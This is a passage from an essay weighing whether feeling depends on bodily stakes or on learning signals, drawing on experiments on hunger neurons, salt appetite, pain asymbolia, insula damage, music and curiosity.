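The cerebellum helps keep an animal alive. A monkey whose eyes wobbled whenever it moved its head would have trouble judging a jump between branches. If every learning signal in a body with stakes were affective, errors in the vestibulo-ocular reflex would be affective too. The case therefore suggests that error-gated plasticity does not guarantee affect, even in a system that can die.

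Defenders of the stakes view never claimed that bodily stakes were sufficient for feeling, so they need to say what else a felt signal has. They could require the error to concern a variable that the body must keep within limits, such as glucose or temperature. This would exclude the cerebellar error, because the slip of an image across the retina is not such a variable, but it would not exclude the errors that correct blood pressure when someone stands up.

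The combined view handles these two examples better. It excludes the cerebellar error because that error isn't about a bodily need, and it can exclude the blood-pressure reflex because the reflex doesn't require learning. It has more trouble with the frustrated participants in Mazzoni and Krakauer's experiment, who raise the same difficulty as the disappointed chess player.

### Which outcomes matter

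Defenders of the learning-signal view reply that most of these examples involve the wrong sort of error. In their view, an affective error has to concern an outcome, the brain has to broadcast it widely, and it has to steer choice. The examples compare as follows:

| Error | Broadcast widely? | About a better or worse outcome? | Steers choice? | Feeling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image slip during head turns | No, each Purkinje cell has its own climbing fibre | No, about the accuracy of a reflex | No | None evident |
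| Cursor not where the motor system predicted | Not measured | No, about the accuracy of a movement | No | None reported |
| Cursor missing the wanted target | Not measured | Yes | Yes, through re-aiming | Frustration |
| Drink with an unexpected flavour | Yes, through dopamine | No, if the flavours are equally good | Possibly, through what the rat learns | Unknown |

The reply fits the human evidence well, but it depends mostly on the idea of a better or worse outcome, which needs a definition. If the phrase just meant an outcome that produces feeling, the theory would be circular.

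It is too broad to say that an outcome matters to a system whenever the system works to bring it about. By that definition, the unnoticed error would matter as much as the frustrating one. In the pointing task, the motor system worked to make the cursor go where it had predicted, even when this interfered with what the person was trying to do. Mazzoni and Krakauer write that the motor system "cannot tolerate" a mismatch between planned and actual movements.

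A stricter definition would be that an outcome matters to a creature if it can weigh that outcome against others and choose accordingly. A participant could decide that hitting the target wasn't worth the effort, or try harder for a bonus. She had no such choice about the automatic adaptation, which continued at its usual rate while she tried to cancel it. A rat that would work equally hard for either flavour gives no weight to the difference. The definition sorts these cases correctly without reference to the body. Sad films fit it less easily, because the viewer can't choose what happens in them, although she might choose not to watch another.

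Defining outcomes by bodily need would give a firmer standard but would fit the pointing task less well. A defender of the stakes view would have to trace the participants' frustration to a learned link between accuracy and bodily needs, perhaps through approval or money. Such a link may exist, since the participants were paid, for instance, but nothing in the experiment suggests that their frustration depended on it.

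"Outcomes that matter" can therefore be defined without bodily need, as long as one accepts everything that then fits the definition. A program that plans delivery routes can weigh fuel against time and choose accordingly, so late deliveries would matter to it in the required sense. This is compatible with the modest version of the learning-signal view, which applies only to creatures that are already conscious. The strict version implies either that the program feels something when a van is late, or that weighing outcomes isn't enough unless the standard used to weigh them is in some sense the program's own.

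## Does feeling track the body's needs or the signals of them?

An animal has at least one standard that is clearly its own, the bodily condition it must maintain to survive. If valence depends on that standard, changing what the body needs should change how good or bad the same thing feels. Experiments on temperature, salt and hunger suggest that this often happens. But a need can affect the brain only through a signal, and in some patients the signals of a need or injury never arrive, or arrive without their usual effect.

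### The same stimulus in a different bodily state

In 1971 the physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed the word alliesthesia for a change in how pleasant a stimulus feels that comes from a change inside the body. Cool water on the hand is pleasant to someone who is too hot and unpleasant to someone who is cold. Balduzzi cites Cabanac for the fact that a meal tastes better to a hungry person than to a full one. The stimulus is the same in each case, so the difference must come from information about the rest of the body. People can report the change, which makes this more direct evidence about valence than a rat's behavior.

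Salt allows a stricter test because laboratory animals almost never run short of it. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out that experimenters can therefore give an animal a need it has never had. In one experiment, rats learned that the brief appearance of a metal lever signaled a taste as salty as the Dead Sea, and the lever came to repel them. The experimenters then depleted the rats of sodium. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although such strong salt had always tasted disgusting to them.

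A learning rule that stores a single value for the lever can't produce this result, because a value of −1 at the end of training would stay at −1 until the rat tasted salt again and found it good. The rats must have remembered that the lever predicted salt and evaluated salt according to their current need, as agents do in one version of Keramati and Gutkin's model. The need changed the lever's value without any new prediction error about salt.

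Dopamine responses to salt depend on need, as Ozawa and colleagues' mice showed, and they can also depend on what the animal needed during training. Cone and colleagues (2016) trained rats to expect salt after a cue, either when the rats were short of sodium or when their sodium was in balance. They then tested the rats in one state or the other, with about five animals in each group. van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, describe these results:

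| | Tested short of sodium | Tested in balance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Trained short of sodium** | Dopamine rises at the cue | No response |
| **Trained in balance** | Dopamine rises at the salt | No response |

Only the first group showed the textbook pattern seen with the tone and the juice. The rats trained in sodium balance responded to salt once they needed it, but their dopamine neurons responded as if the salt were unexpected and the rats had learned nothing from the cue.

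Van Swieten and Bogacz explain this by multiplying both the salt and the rat's expectation of it by the current need. When the need is close to zero, so is the error, and the rat learns very little. Their learning rule multiplies the error by the need again, so an animal with ten times the need learns a hundred times as much from its first taste.

The lever experiment is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Those rats also learned about their cue while they had plenty of sodium, yet they used that knowledge as soon as they needed salt. The two experiments used different cues and measured different things, which may explain the difference. Or the rats in both experiments may have learned what the cue predicted, but stored it somewhere that the dopamine response to the cue didn't reflect.

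The dopamine response depends on the taste of salt as well as the need for it. Duriez and colleagues describe a finding that amiloride, a drug that blocks sodium channels, abolishes the response in sodium-depleted rats when applied to the tongue. The rats still need salt and have it in their mouths, but the drug blocks the taste signal. Lithium chloride, by contrast, produces the signal without meeting the need.

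### Switching on hunger in a well-fed mouse

Hunger could make an animal eat by making food more attractive, or by being unpleasant in itself, so that eating brings relief. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015) tested these possibilities by controlling AGRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that respond to hormones signalling a shortage of energy. When experimenters activate these neurons, a well-fed mouse starts eating within minutes.

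The researchers gave well-fed mice two flavoured gels that contained no nutrients. The mice ate one flavour while light activated their AGRP neurons and the other while it did not. Afterwards they liked the first flavour less than before. In hungry mice, the researchers used a drug to quieten the neurons, and the mice came to prefer the flavour they had eaten while the neurons were quietened. Hungry mice also spent more time in a chamber where they had received the drug, even though it contained no food. Well-fed mice showed no such preference, presumably because they had little hunger for the drug to relieve.

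In another test, well-fed mice that had learned to press a lever for food pellets at first pressed about as often as hungry mice when their AGRP neurons were activated. But the light activating the neurons stayed on however much they ate, and over 15 sessions their pressing fell almost to the level of mice without stimulation. Hungry mice kept pressing. Betley and colleagues concluded that food loses some of its value when eating it can't turn off the hunger signal. The stimulated mice still ate as much as ever when food was freely available, so they hadn't come to dislike it.

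Activating neurons that promote thirst also taught mice to avoid the associated cues. These results suggest that some signals of need are themselves unpleasant and that animals learn from the relief when the signals stop. They also show that the signal can have this effect without the need, because the mice that avoided the stimulation had eaten as much as they wanted.

The signal doesn't follow the need exactly in ordinary life either. When the researchers recorded from AGRP neurons in hungry mice, activity fell rapidly in response to food cues, before any nutrients could have reached the blood. The neurons' activity seems to reflect both the current shortage and the relief expected soon, which makes it an example of allostasis. If hunger follows this activity, it should begin to ease when food appears, even though the body still needs the food just as much.

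The unpleasantness was mild compared with that of an electric shock. Pairing a chamber with stimulation didn't reliably make mice avoid it. They learned to avoid one side only when stimulation started each time they entered it and stopped when they left. Stimulation after a drink of saccharin didn't make them averse to the taste, as a nauseating drug would have. The researchers also failed to train mice to press a lever to turn the stimulation off.

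*Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports an apparently opposite result. Mice whose AGRP neurons were stimulated before a meal came to prefer its flavour, and a single pairing could make them overeat it later. The proposed explanation is that AGRP neurons stop firing once an animal detects food, so their most important effects on eating must outlast the firing.

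The two findings concern different moments and could both be right. Hunger could be unpleasant while the neurons are firing and also make food more attractive afterward. Neither experiment measured feeling, but Betley and colleagues note that people describe a lack of food as unpleasant and say that eating relieves it.

### A faster heart with and without danger

Some bodily signals have no valence of their own. In *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023) used light to control the heart rate of freely moving mice. A racing heart is a normal part of fear, so if its signals to the brain were unpleasant in themselves, the mice should have avoided places where their hearts sped up, but they did not.

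Mice that could move between two connected chambers, one of which turned on an optical pacemaker that raised their heart rate, had no preference between them, according to Stanford Medicine (2023). The faster heart rate affected their behavior only when there was a hint of danger. It kept them closer to the walls in a large open area, where mice are usually wary. It also made them less willing to press a lever for water, but only if the lever occasionally delivered a small shock.

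This is good causal evidence that the body can influence an emotional state, since the experimenters changed the heart rate and the behaviour followed. *Cardiac optogenetics* (Rodriguez-Rozada, Frantz and Tovote, 2023) adds that the posterior insula mediated the effect. But the signal from the heart made a risky situation worse without making a safe one bad. Seth could say that the brain was estimating why the heart was racing, and that it included danger in that estimate only when there was other evidence of danger. The same principle would help Damasio's account with the difficulty that the chess player's heart might also have beaten faster if she had won.

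Mice learned to avoid the side of a chamber where researchers activated their hunger neurons, but not the chamber where researchers sped up their hearts. Both involve bodily signals, so that alone can't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that hunger neurons signal a shortage the animal ought to correct, whereas a fast heart can be part of running, playing or mating.

### Needs and injuries that people don't feel

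Low blood glucose usually makes people sweat, tremble and feel hungry, and someone with diabetes who recognises these symptoms can eat some sugar. But Balduzzi notes that people with long-standing diabetes can lose the warning symptoms, a condition known as hypoglycaemia unawareness. They may become confused or unconscious from low glucose without first feeling that something is wrong. They need glucose as urgently as before, and are in more danger because they don't feel the need.

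Many of the warning symptoms come from the body's response to falling glucose, including the release of adrenaline. In hypoglycaemia unawareness, that response is also weaker. The condition therefore shows that a serious need can go unfelt, but not that feeling can disappear while regulation continues normally.

Injury can also go unfelt. Nociceptors are nerve endings that respond to damage or the threat of it. Balduzzi cites reports of children born without nociception who injure themselves badly without feeling pain. Even in healthy people, brain tissue contains no nociceptors, so a stroke can destroy a large area of cortex painlessly, while a small lesion in the pathways that carry signals from the body can cause severe pain. How much pain people feel depends much more on what happens to the signal than on the amount of damage.

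These cases fit the stakes view if that view requires a signal as well as a need. They are a problem only for the view that bodily trouble feels bad simply because it is bad for the body.

A signal can also reach the brain and still not hurt in the usual way. In 1928 Schilder and Stengel described a patient who could tell sharp from dull anywhere on the body but didn't recognise painful stimuli as unpleasant. They called the condition pain asymbolia. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases. Berthier and colleagues described six of them, in patients who could perceive and identify painful stimuli but showed very little emotional or behavioural response.

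Patients with pain asymbolia still felt pain, but it lost much of its unpleasantness and much of its control over their behaviour, so the condition doesn't separate those two effects. This fits the learning-signal view, on which a signal that no longer controls behaviour should no longer feel bad. It is also compatible with the stakes view, whose defenders can say that the signal no longer helps protect the body.

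The anatomy of asymbolia is uncertain. The neurologist Norman Geschwind suggested that damage to the insula cuts the connection between the cortex that registers touch and pain and the limbic system, which includes the amygdala. But Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) point out in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* that Berthier's patients had damage on only one side of the brain, that the damage often extended beyond the insula, and that the tests took place soon after their strokes. No later study has replicated the finding that insula damage causes asymbolia.

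From the 1950s onwards, surgeons tried to produce a similar separation by damaging the anterior cingulate cortex of patients with chronic pain. Many patients said their pain was still there but distressed them less. Most of these studies lacked proper controls. The only two that applied measured amounts of painful heat or cold after such an operation found that patients rated it as more unpleasant than they had before surgery.

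A defender of the stakes view can't answer the cases of unfelt injury just by adding that the brain must receive a signal, because the brain receives signals about blood pressure all day, usually without any feeling.

Perhaps, as Seth's account suggested, bodily regulation is felt only when it requires a choice. That remains a conjecture, because felt and unfelt regulation also use different nerves and parts of the brain, which could explain the difference instead.

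### Losing the spinal cord's signals

If bodily signals help produce emotion, people who lose many of those signals should feel less emotion. Spinal cord injuries provide a natural test, because the spinal cord carries most sensation from the trunk and limbs. Higher injuries cut off sensation from more of the body.

In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann, who had a spinal cord injury himself, published interviews with 25 men with such injuries. They said they felt less anger, fear and sexual excitement than before, and the men injured highest on the spinal cord reported the greatest loss. Some said they acted angry when the situation called for it, but without the heat that anger used to have. Yet the men also reported becoming more sentimental, for example crying more readily at a farewell.

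Later studies found little sign of such a loss. Bermond and colleagues (1991) also asked people to compare their emotions before and after a spinal injury. Most said their feelings were at least as strong as before, and fear had often become stronger, although they noticed less disturbance in their bodies. Deady and colleagues (2010) measured emotional awareness, expressivity and memory for emotional material in people with spinal injuries and also found no general dulling of emotion.

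Hohmann and Bermond both relied on people's memories of how they had felt years earlier, and a spinal injury changes much more than the signals reaching the brain. Someone who can't run away has more reason to be afraid, and a man may become less angry because he is older. Age doesn't as easily explain Hohmann's finding that higher injuries brought greater losses, but higher injuries also cause more severe disability. The evidence gives some reason to think that signals through the spinal cord affect the quality or strength of certain emotions, and better reason to think that people can have intense emotions without most of those signals.

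This is less damaging to Damasio than it may seem, because the brain still receives signals from the body after a spinal injury. The vagus nerve runs from the heart, lungs and gut to the brainstem without passing through the spinal cord. Other nerves that bypass the cord carry sensation from the face and head, and hormones and other chemicals still reach the brain in the blood. People with high injuries can still have a dry mouth, a lump in the throat or tears in their eyes, which might help explain the sentimentality Hohmann's men described.

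### Feeling without an insula

Brain damage can destroy the insula, one of the places where these signals arrive. Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013), in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, studied patient B., a man who fell ill with herpes simplex encephalitis in 1975, aged 48. The virus destroyed his insula on both sides. All aspects of feeling that the researchers examined were intact. He should have had no feelings if the insula were the sole source of human feelings, as some researchers had come to believe.

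The finding counts strongly against the idea that the insula is necessary for feeling, and so against Craig's account of where human feelings arise. It gives weaker support to Damasio's view that they arise in the brainstem. Damasio and colleagues propose that the cortex then produces feelings again and relates them to decisions and imagination. Patient B.'s brainstem and other areas of his cortex could still receive signals from the body through nerves and the blood, so his case doesn't show that the brainstem alone can produce feeling.

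Feinstein and colleagues tested Roger, a 55-year-old patient with even wider damage. At 28 he had survived the same kind of encephalitis, which destroyed 90 per cent of his insula, 99 per cent of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala. Brain scans regularly show activity in these regions when people are in pain, and many researchers had attributed the unpleasantness of pain to them.

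On four days, Roger put a hand into water at 0°C behind a curtain, after a period in water at 33°C. The researchers didn't tell him beforehand which temperature to expect. Because he had severe amnesia, they repeated the instructions every 30 seconds while he rated either how intense the pain was or how unpleasant it was. His ratings reached the top of the scale in three of the cold trials and 8.7 out of 10 in the other, but stayed near zero in the warm water. He took his hand out of the cold water after an average of 87 seconds, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men, although they were much younger on average. His face, voice and bodily responses also showed pain.

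Roger's suffering is hard to reconcile with Geschwind's explanation of asymbolia. If pain becomes unpleasant only when signals pass through the insula to the amygdala, a man without an amygdala should not find ice water unbearable. Perhaps his brain had developed another route in the 27 years since his illness, and Berthier's patients had not had time to develop one. But Feinstein and colleagues suggest that the damaged regions normally help regulate pain, which would also explain why Roger seemed to feel more pain than other people.

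The damage had largely spared Roger's brainstem, his thalamus and the areas of cortex that register touch and pain, so these regions could still receive signals from his hand. The insula can therefore contribute to feeling, as it seems to when a mouse's heart races in a dangerous place, without being the only brain region where a bodily signal can become unpleasant.

None of these patients had lost all signals from the body. Someone who had lost them all and still felt joy or distress would refute the causal claim that feeling always depends on current bodily signals. Without such a case, Damasio can attribute any remaining feeling to the routes from the body that are still intact. He can also argue that the brain can change its map of the body without the body changing first. That reply is consistent with the evidence, but the more routes his account allows, the less a case of preserved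 feeling can support it.

### When the signal is wrong

For hunger, thirst, salt appetite and pain, valence follows the need that the brain detects or predicts. The well-fed mice show that the brain can detect a need that doesn't exist. People can also feel hungry when they aren't short of energy, and Balduzzi mentions hormones that signal an empty stomach as one cause. Betley and colleagues found that injecting mice with ghrelin, one of these hormones, increased activity in 81 per cent of the AGRP neurons they recorded.

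A defender of the stakes view can treat false hunger, like the pleasure of saccharin, as a mistaken signal that is still part of how the body regulates itself. Damasio and Carvalho (2013), in *The nature of feelings*, write that feelings "signify" things such as physiological need, tissue injury and threats to the organism. If feelings can signify a need, they can also do so wrongly.

The defender can even use false signals to support their view. Stimulating AGRP neurons makes a well-fed mouse look for food rather than shade or a mate. The obvious explanation is that these neurons normally help correct a shortage of energy, and the rest of the brain responds as if there were one. It would be hard to explain why the effect resembles hunger in particular, or what is false about the signal, without mentioning bodily regulation.

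But this explains what kind of feeling it is better than it explains why the feeling is bad. The stimulated mouse lacks nothing its body needs, yet the stimulation makes flavours and places less attractive and affects where the mouse goes. A defender of the learning-signal view can say that, if the mouse is conscious, these effects are enough to make the state unpleasant. On this view, the link to real shortages explains only how mice came to have such neurons.

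Researchers could explore this disagreement further by permanently disconnecting a mouse's AGRP neurons from the hormones and nerves that signal its energy level, then activating the neurons with light. If the mouse still avoided the stimulation even though the neurons no longer measured anything, its aversion would depend on what the neurons do to the rest of the brain, not on any continuing connection to its energy supply. A defender of the stakes view could answer that the neurons still have their effects because of a history of regulation, or that the mouse as a whole still has a body to keep alive. Either answer would preserve the view, but it would place the stakes in the animal's history or life rather than in the particular feeling.

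## Pleasure and distress without a bodily need

Many feelings don't seem to concern the body at all, unlike hunger and pain, which concern it even when the signal behind them is false. A person can enjoy a song or a mathematical proof, or grieve for a stranger she read about in the news, while her temperature, her blood glucose and everything else her body regulates stay within range. Such cases are the most common counterexample to the stakes view, and the chess player's disappointment is one of them. Experiments on music and curiosity give this counterexample some support, although they measured different things and not all of them measured pleasure.

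### Music as a reward

*Musical reward prediction errors engage the nucleus accumbens and motivate learning* (Gold, Mas-Herrero and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people learn from music as they do from food or money. McGill University's *The unexpected creates reward when listening to music* (2019) describes the task. Twenty volunteers chose a colour and then a direction, and each choice had some probability of leading to a pleasant, consonant piece of music or an unpleasant, dissonant one. The volunteers gradually learned which choices to make while a scanner recorded their brain activity.

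The researchers estimated the reward prediction error for each choice and found that it correlated with activity in the nucleus accumbens. People with the strongest correlation learned the most.

A correlation can't show that such errors cause musical pleasure, although the university calls this the first evidence that they do. De Fleurian, Harrison and colleagues add in *Reward prediction tells us less than expected about musical pleasure* that the volunteers based their predictions on colours and directions, not on the music. Hansen, Dietz and Vuust (2017) had already distinguished predicting the next chord from predicting how much one will like it, in *Predictions and the brain*. Gold's task tested only the second kind, although people make many predictions of the first kind in ordinary listening. De Fleurian and colleagues also found that the link between accumbens activity and learning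 was no longer statistically significant after they removed a few outliers.

They do accept that music can work as a reward, and the counterexample depends on little else from the study. People learned to choose a colour because it led to pleasant chords, even though the chords supplied nothing to their bodies.

Ferreri and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, changed dopamine signalling with drugs to test whether it affects people's pleasure and motivation when they listen to music. In a double-blind experiment, 27 healthy people listened to music in three sessions. They took levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, in one session; risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors, in another; and a placebo in the third. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased both their pleasure and their motivation, including their willingness to buy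 a song, and risperidone reduced both.

In the preprint *Dopaminergic signalling modulates reward-driven music memory consolidation* (2020), the same group gave similar drugs to 29 people who were trying to memorise unfamiliar music. The dopamine precursor made the music more pleasant and easier to recognise later, and the blocker did the reverse. Both effects appeared only in people who were more sensitive to musical reward.

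These results are good evidence that dopamine affects musical pleasure. They are weaker evidence that prediction errors do, because the drugs alter dopamine signalling for hours, not just during the brief bursts that carry an error. The results are also hard to reconcile with Berridge and Robinson's finding that rats still reacted to sugar with apparent pleasure after losing most of their dopamine. ICREA, a Catalan research institution, acknowledges this conflict in its summary of the music research and suggests that dopamine may play a different role in abstract pleasures. Alternatively, people who rate their enjoyment of a song may partly be reporting how much they want to hear it.

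Emotional responses to music involve opioids as well as dopamine. *Anhedonia to music and mu-opioids* (Mallik, Chanda and Levitin, 2017) found that naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, weakened both people's positive and negative emotional responses to music.

### Paying for the answers to trivia questions

Kang, Hsu and colleagues, in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, studied curiosity with 40 trivia questions. Nineteen students in a scanner read each question, guessed silently, rated their curiosity and confidence, and then saw the answer. The questions that made them most curious produced more activity in the left caudate, a region that other experiments had linked to anticipating reward. The researchers found no such difference in the nucleus accumbens.

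Caudate activity could also reflect attention, so Kang and colleagues tested whether people would give something up for an answer. Ten students received 25 tokens to spend on the answers to 50 questions, so buying one answer meant giving up another. Twenty more had to wait between 5 and 25 seconds for an answer, and could skip it at any time. Both groups were more willing to spend tokens or wait when they were more curious. The second group waited 3.7 seconds longer for each standard deviation increase in curiosity.

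Curiosity also improved learning. Twelve students in another experiment took a surprise test 11 to 16 days later. For questions they had originally got wrong, they were more likely to remember the answer if they had been curious about it. *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* describes a later study in which Gruber and colleagues found the same benefit, which extended to memory for unrelated faces that people saw while waiting for an answer. In that study, curiosity did correlate with activity in the nucleus accumbens and in the midbrain regions that contain dopamine neurons. *Neural responses to state curiosity in young children*, however, reports no difference in the accumbens between more and less curious states. The evidence that people value useless answers is therefore stronger than the evidence about which brain regions are involved.

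People may value an answer without enjoying it. Kang and colleagues compare curiosity to hunger. If the comparison holds, not knowing may be mildly unpleasant and the answer may bring relief. We can't tell relief from pleasure by the tokens people spent, but either would be affect without an obvious bodily need.

### Rats that choose stimulation over food

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, found that rats would press a lever to deliver current to certain parts of their own brains. Olds was soon writing about "pleasure centers". Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, made hungry rats choose between pressing for food and pressing for stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose stimulation so often that they got too little food to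 survive.

Self-stimulation may be a case of "wanting" without pleasure, since a rat can press a lever without enjoying the result. When Berridge and Valenstein electrically stimulated the lateral hypothalamus in rats, the rats ate eagerly but showed no extra signs of liking the food. Self-stimulation may therefore be a less serious problem for the stakes view than it appears, even though the animal pursues the signal while its body fails.

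The location of the electrodes also offers some support for the stakes view. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every animal that ate when the experimenters stimulated it also stimulated itself at a high rate. Depriving the animals of food often made them stimulate themselves much more. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, found that some hypothalamic neurons activated by rewarding stimulation in monkeys also responded when a hungry monkey received food. The current may therefore imitate a signal about food, as saccharin does, but much more strongly. This explanation doesn't cover every electrode, because the 1962 paper describes the feeding system as only one of the places where stimulation is rewarding.

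Songs and trivia are harder to explain as false signals of food. Defenders of the stakes view have four replies that might cover them.

### Pleasures that once helped survival

It is plausible that people enjoy knowledge because this pleasure helped their ancestors survive, but the case for music is weaker. Buyalskaya and Camerer write in *The neuroeconomics of epistemic curiosity* that researchers presume curiosity to be useful for building up a picture of the world, even when a particular fact has no use. Mallik and colleagues infer that music has an evolutionary origin because it is universal and moves people deeply, but Ferreri and colleagues, quoted by Bownds (2019) in *Our emotional reward from music is modulated by dopamine*, see no specific survival advantage in it. Music could be a by-product that happens to please brains that evolved to follow voices and predict sounds.

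Even if all these pleasures once aided survival, that would support only the historical claim about where feeling came from. A defender of the stakes view could reply that a feeling belongs to bodily regulation whenever natural selection shaped it for that purpose, just as a diseased heart is still an organ for pumping blood. But natural selection shaped nearly every animal capacity in this way, including colour vision. If the reply were right, no animal's feelings could count against the stakes view, and the view would no longer explain why a melody is pleasant and a grey wall is not.

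### Needs that have not arisen yet

Allostasis acts on predicted needs, so a feeling could also serve a future need. Knowledge may help someone find food or avoid danger. Singing together may strengthen ties with people who will help her when she is ill. If all such pleasures worked this way, they would be part of bodily regulation and no longer a counterexample. This would support the claim that bodily stakes are necessary, though the claim would still generalise from the feelings of living things.

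If a pleasure depends on a predicted need, it should grow or shrink with the expected usefulness of the thing. Curiosity about trivia seems to depend largely on something else. Kang and colleagues fitted this equation to their students' ratings, where P is the student's confidence in her guess, from 0 to 1, and curiosity is in standard deviations from her own average:

curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P)

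People were most curious when they were about half sure of the answer, whatever the question was about. Curiosity was about +0.51 for a student who was half sure (P = 0.5), compared with −0.49 for one with no idea (P = 0) and −0.88 for one who was certain (P = 1). Uncertainty explained only part of the variation, with a correlation of 0.44. Usefulness might explain some of the rest, but people also want information they know is useless. In card games, players have paid to find out early what they had won, though knowing couldn't change their winnings.

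A defender can answer, probably correctly, that a general appetite for information is useful on average, even if most of the facts it collects are worthless. But then the player's brain isn't predicting any bodily need when she pays to see her cards. Only natural selection has "predicted" one, in the same metaphorical sense in which it registers the timing of Godfrey-Smith's corals, so the defender is again making a claim about origins. Grief for a stranger is even harder for the defender to explain, because the death is in the past and the mourner never depended on the person who died.

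### The energy cost of surprise

Another reply is that the relevant bodily need is the brain's need for energy, which is large. If unexpected signals take more energy to process than expected ones, then reducing prediction errors saves energy. Suddenly understanding a proof would then benefit the body slightly, even if the proof has nothing to do with food or danger. This would support the claim that bodily stakes are necessary only if the pleasure varied with the energy saved.

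This reply is hard to reconcile with how people respond to surprises. Suppose one of Gold's volunteers thinks consonance and dissonance are equally likely. If a consonant excerpt counts as 1 and a dissonant one as 0, hearing consonance gives an error of +0.5 and dissonance gives −0.5. Both are equally surprising, so they should place about the same demand on the brain, yet only the consonant excerpt is pleasant.

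The defender could say that pleasure comes afterwards, as the brain reduces the error. Mazzoni and Krakauer's pointing experiment counts against this as a general rule, because the motor system's error shrank while the participants grew more frustrated. People also don't behave as if they wanted to save energy in this way. A single steady tone is easier to predict than a symphony, but few people would rather listen to the tone. The reply could still be right about some pleasures. Experimenters could test it by measuring the brain's energy use while people listen to music and checking whether enjoyment tracks energy use more closely than reward.

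### Chills, pupils and heartbeats

Damasio would reply that music changes the body and the listener feels the change. *Exploring the use of music to promote physical activity* says that musical pleasure often comes with activation of the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, the sweat glands and other organs. *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors* reports that people's pleasure was associated with activity in brain regions involved in interoception, emotion and reward. The body also reacts to trivia. In Kang and colleagues' second experiment, when students were especially curious about a question, their pupils began to widen one or two seconds before the answer appeared and were widest just after it did.

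One patient stopped getting chills from his favourite pieces after a stroke damaged his left amygdala and insula, although he still perceived music normally. The loss fits Damasio's account, since the insula maps the body, but the amygdala damage could equally explain it.

Most of this evidence shows only that pleasure and arousal occur together, and arousal could be an effect of pleasure rather than its cause. There is also little research on musical chills, and *The neurobiology of aesthetic chills* counts just seven studies of what happens in the brain during them. Arousal alone also doesn't determine whether an experience is good or bad, as Hsueh and colleagues found when they sped up the hearts of mice in no danger.

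Better experiments might still confirm that people who can't sense any bodily response get no pleasure from music. That would establish the causal claim for music by showing that the pleasure requires signals from a body, but it wouldn't show that the body has to be at risk. A defender of the bodily-stakes view would also have to show that a shiver at a change of key, which doesn't correct any bodily imbalance, is pleasant because of its connection with staying alive.

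### Living listeners

These experiments don't prove the learning-signal view, because every listener and student in them had a living body that could fail, even though nothing was wrong with it at the time. They show that affect can occur without a present bodily need, but they leave open whether it could occur in something that has no bodily stakes at all.

Enjoyment of songs and proofs counts against the claim that every feeling must regulate some bodily variable, but not against the weaker claim that only a creature with bodily stakes can feel anything. A defender of the stakes view who retreats to the weaker claim can accept that songs and proofs are enjoyable for reasons unrelated to bodily regulation. Bodily stakes would then determine which creatures can have feelings, but they wouldn't explain what makes a feeling good or bad in these cases. The modest version of the learning-signal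 view could explain that.

Its explanation also has a gap. The errors in Gold's task show how people learned which colour led to consonant music, but not why consonance was pleasant, because the researchers had to count it as the reward before they could calculate any errors.

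## The argument that an error signal without stakes is not affect

Gold and colleagues could treat consonant music as a reward because their volunteers already liked it. A programmer has no such constraint. She can reward a program for collecting green squares, and it will learn to collect them as readily as a rat learns to find food, although green squares do nothing for the program. The main philosophical argument for the stakes view starts from this difference. One version, which combines ideas from the philosophers Hans Jonas and John Haugeland and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, has four premises:

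1. To feel good or bad is for something to register as good or bad for oneself.
2. Things can be good or bad for a system only if it has something to lose.
3. An error signal measures distance from a target, and a target that comes from outside gives the system nothing to lose.
4. Only a system that must maintain itself has targets of its own.

Therefore, error-gated plasticity without bodily stakes is not affect.

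### Feeling bad and being badly off

The first premise connects feeling with welfare, which is how well or badly things are going for someone. When a woman puts her hand in ice water, she learns from the pain that the water is cold, and she also experiences the cold as bad for her.

But feelings can misrepresent welfare, as false hunger does. Balduzzi also mentions amputees who feel severe pain in a limb they no longer have, and opioids that relieve pain without healing the injury. If people can feel bad when nothing bad is happening to them, perhaps valence requires only that something be represented as bad. Carruthers's theory, on which valence represents adaptive value, allows for such mistakes. A creature with nothing to lose might then have unpleasant feelings, all of them mistaken.

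One reply is that a signal can be mistaken only if it has a meaning, and that this meaning must have a source. An amputee's phantom pain is a mistake about the missing limb because the same pathways once carried signals of real injuries to it. On this view, no signal could come to mean "this is bad for me" in a creature that had never had anything to lose.

That seems right about pain, but meaning doesn't always require a real example. People can fear ghosts, although no ghost has ever hurt anyone, because they build the idea from things they know about, such as people and death. To use this comparison, the critic of the first premise has to find a similar basis, some real way for things to go badly for a creature without a body. Whether there is one depends on the second premise.

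### What counts as something to lose

A vase can break, but that isn't bad for the vase. Balduzzi makes a similar point about language models. Damage can destroy a model's weights, but the model doesn't avoid or repair it, so he doesn't count the weights as something the model has at stake. The second premise therefore requires more than the possibility of destruction.

Desire-based theories of welfare offer a different account of what more it needs. On these theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. A fire that destroys the only copy of a novelist's manuscript is bad for her even if she is healthy and has plenty of money. If a being without a body could want to finish a novel, such a fire would be bad for it too.

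This objection shows that "something to lose" is ambiguous. If it means a body or a life, the second premise rules out bodiless welfare without argument. If it includes anything a creature wants, the premise is much more plausible but is no longer about the body.

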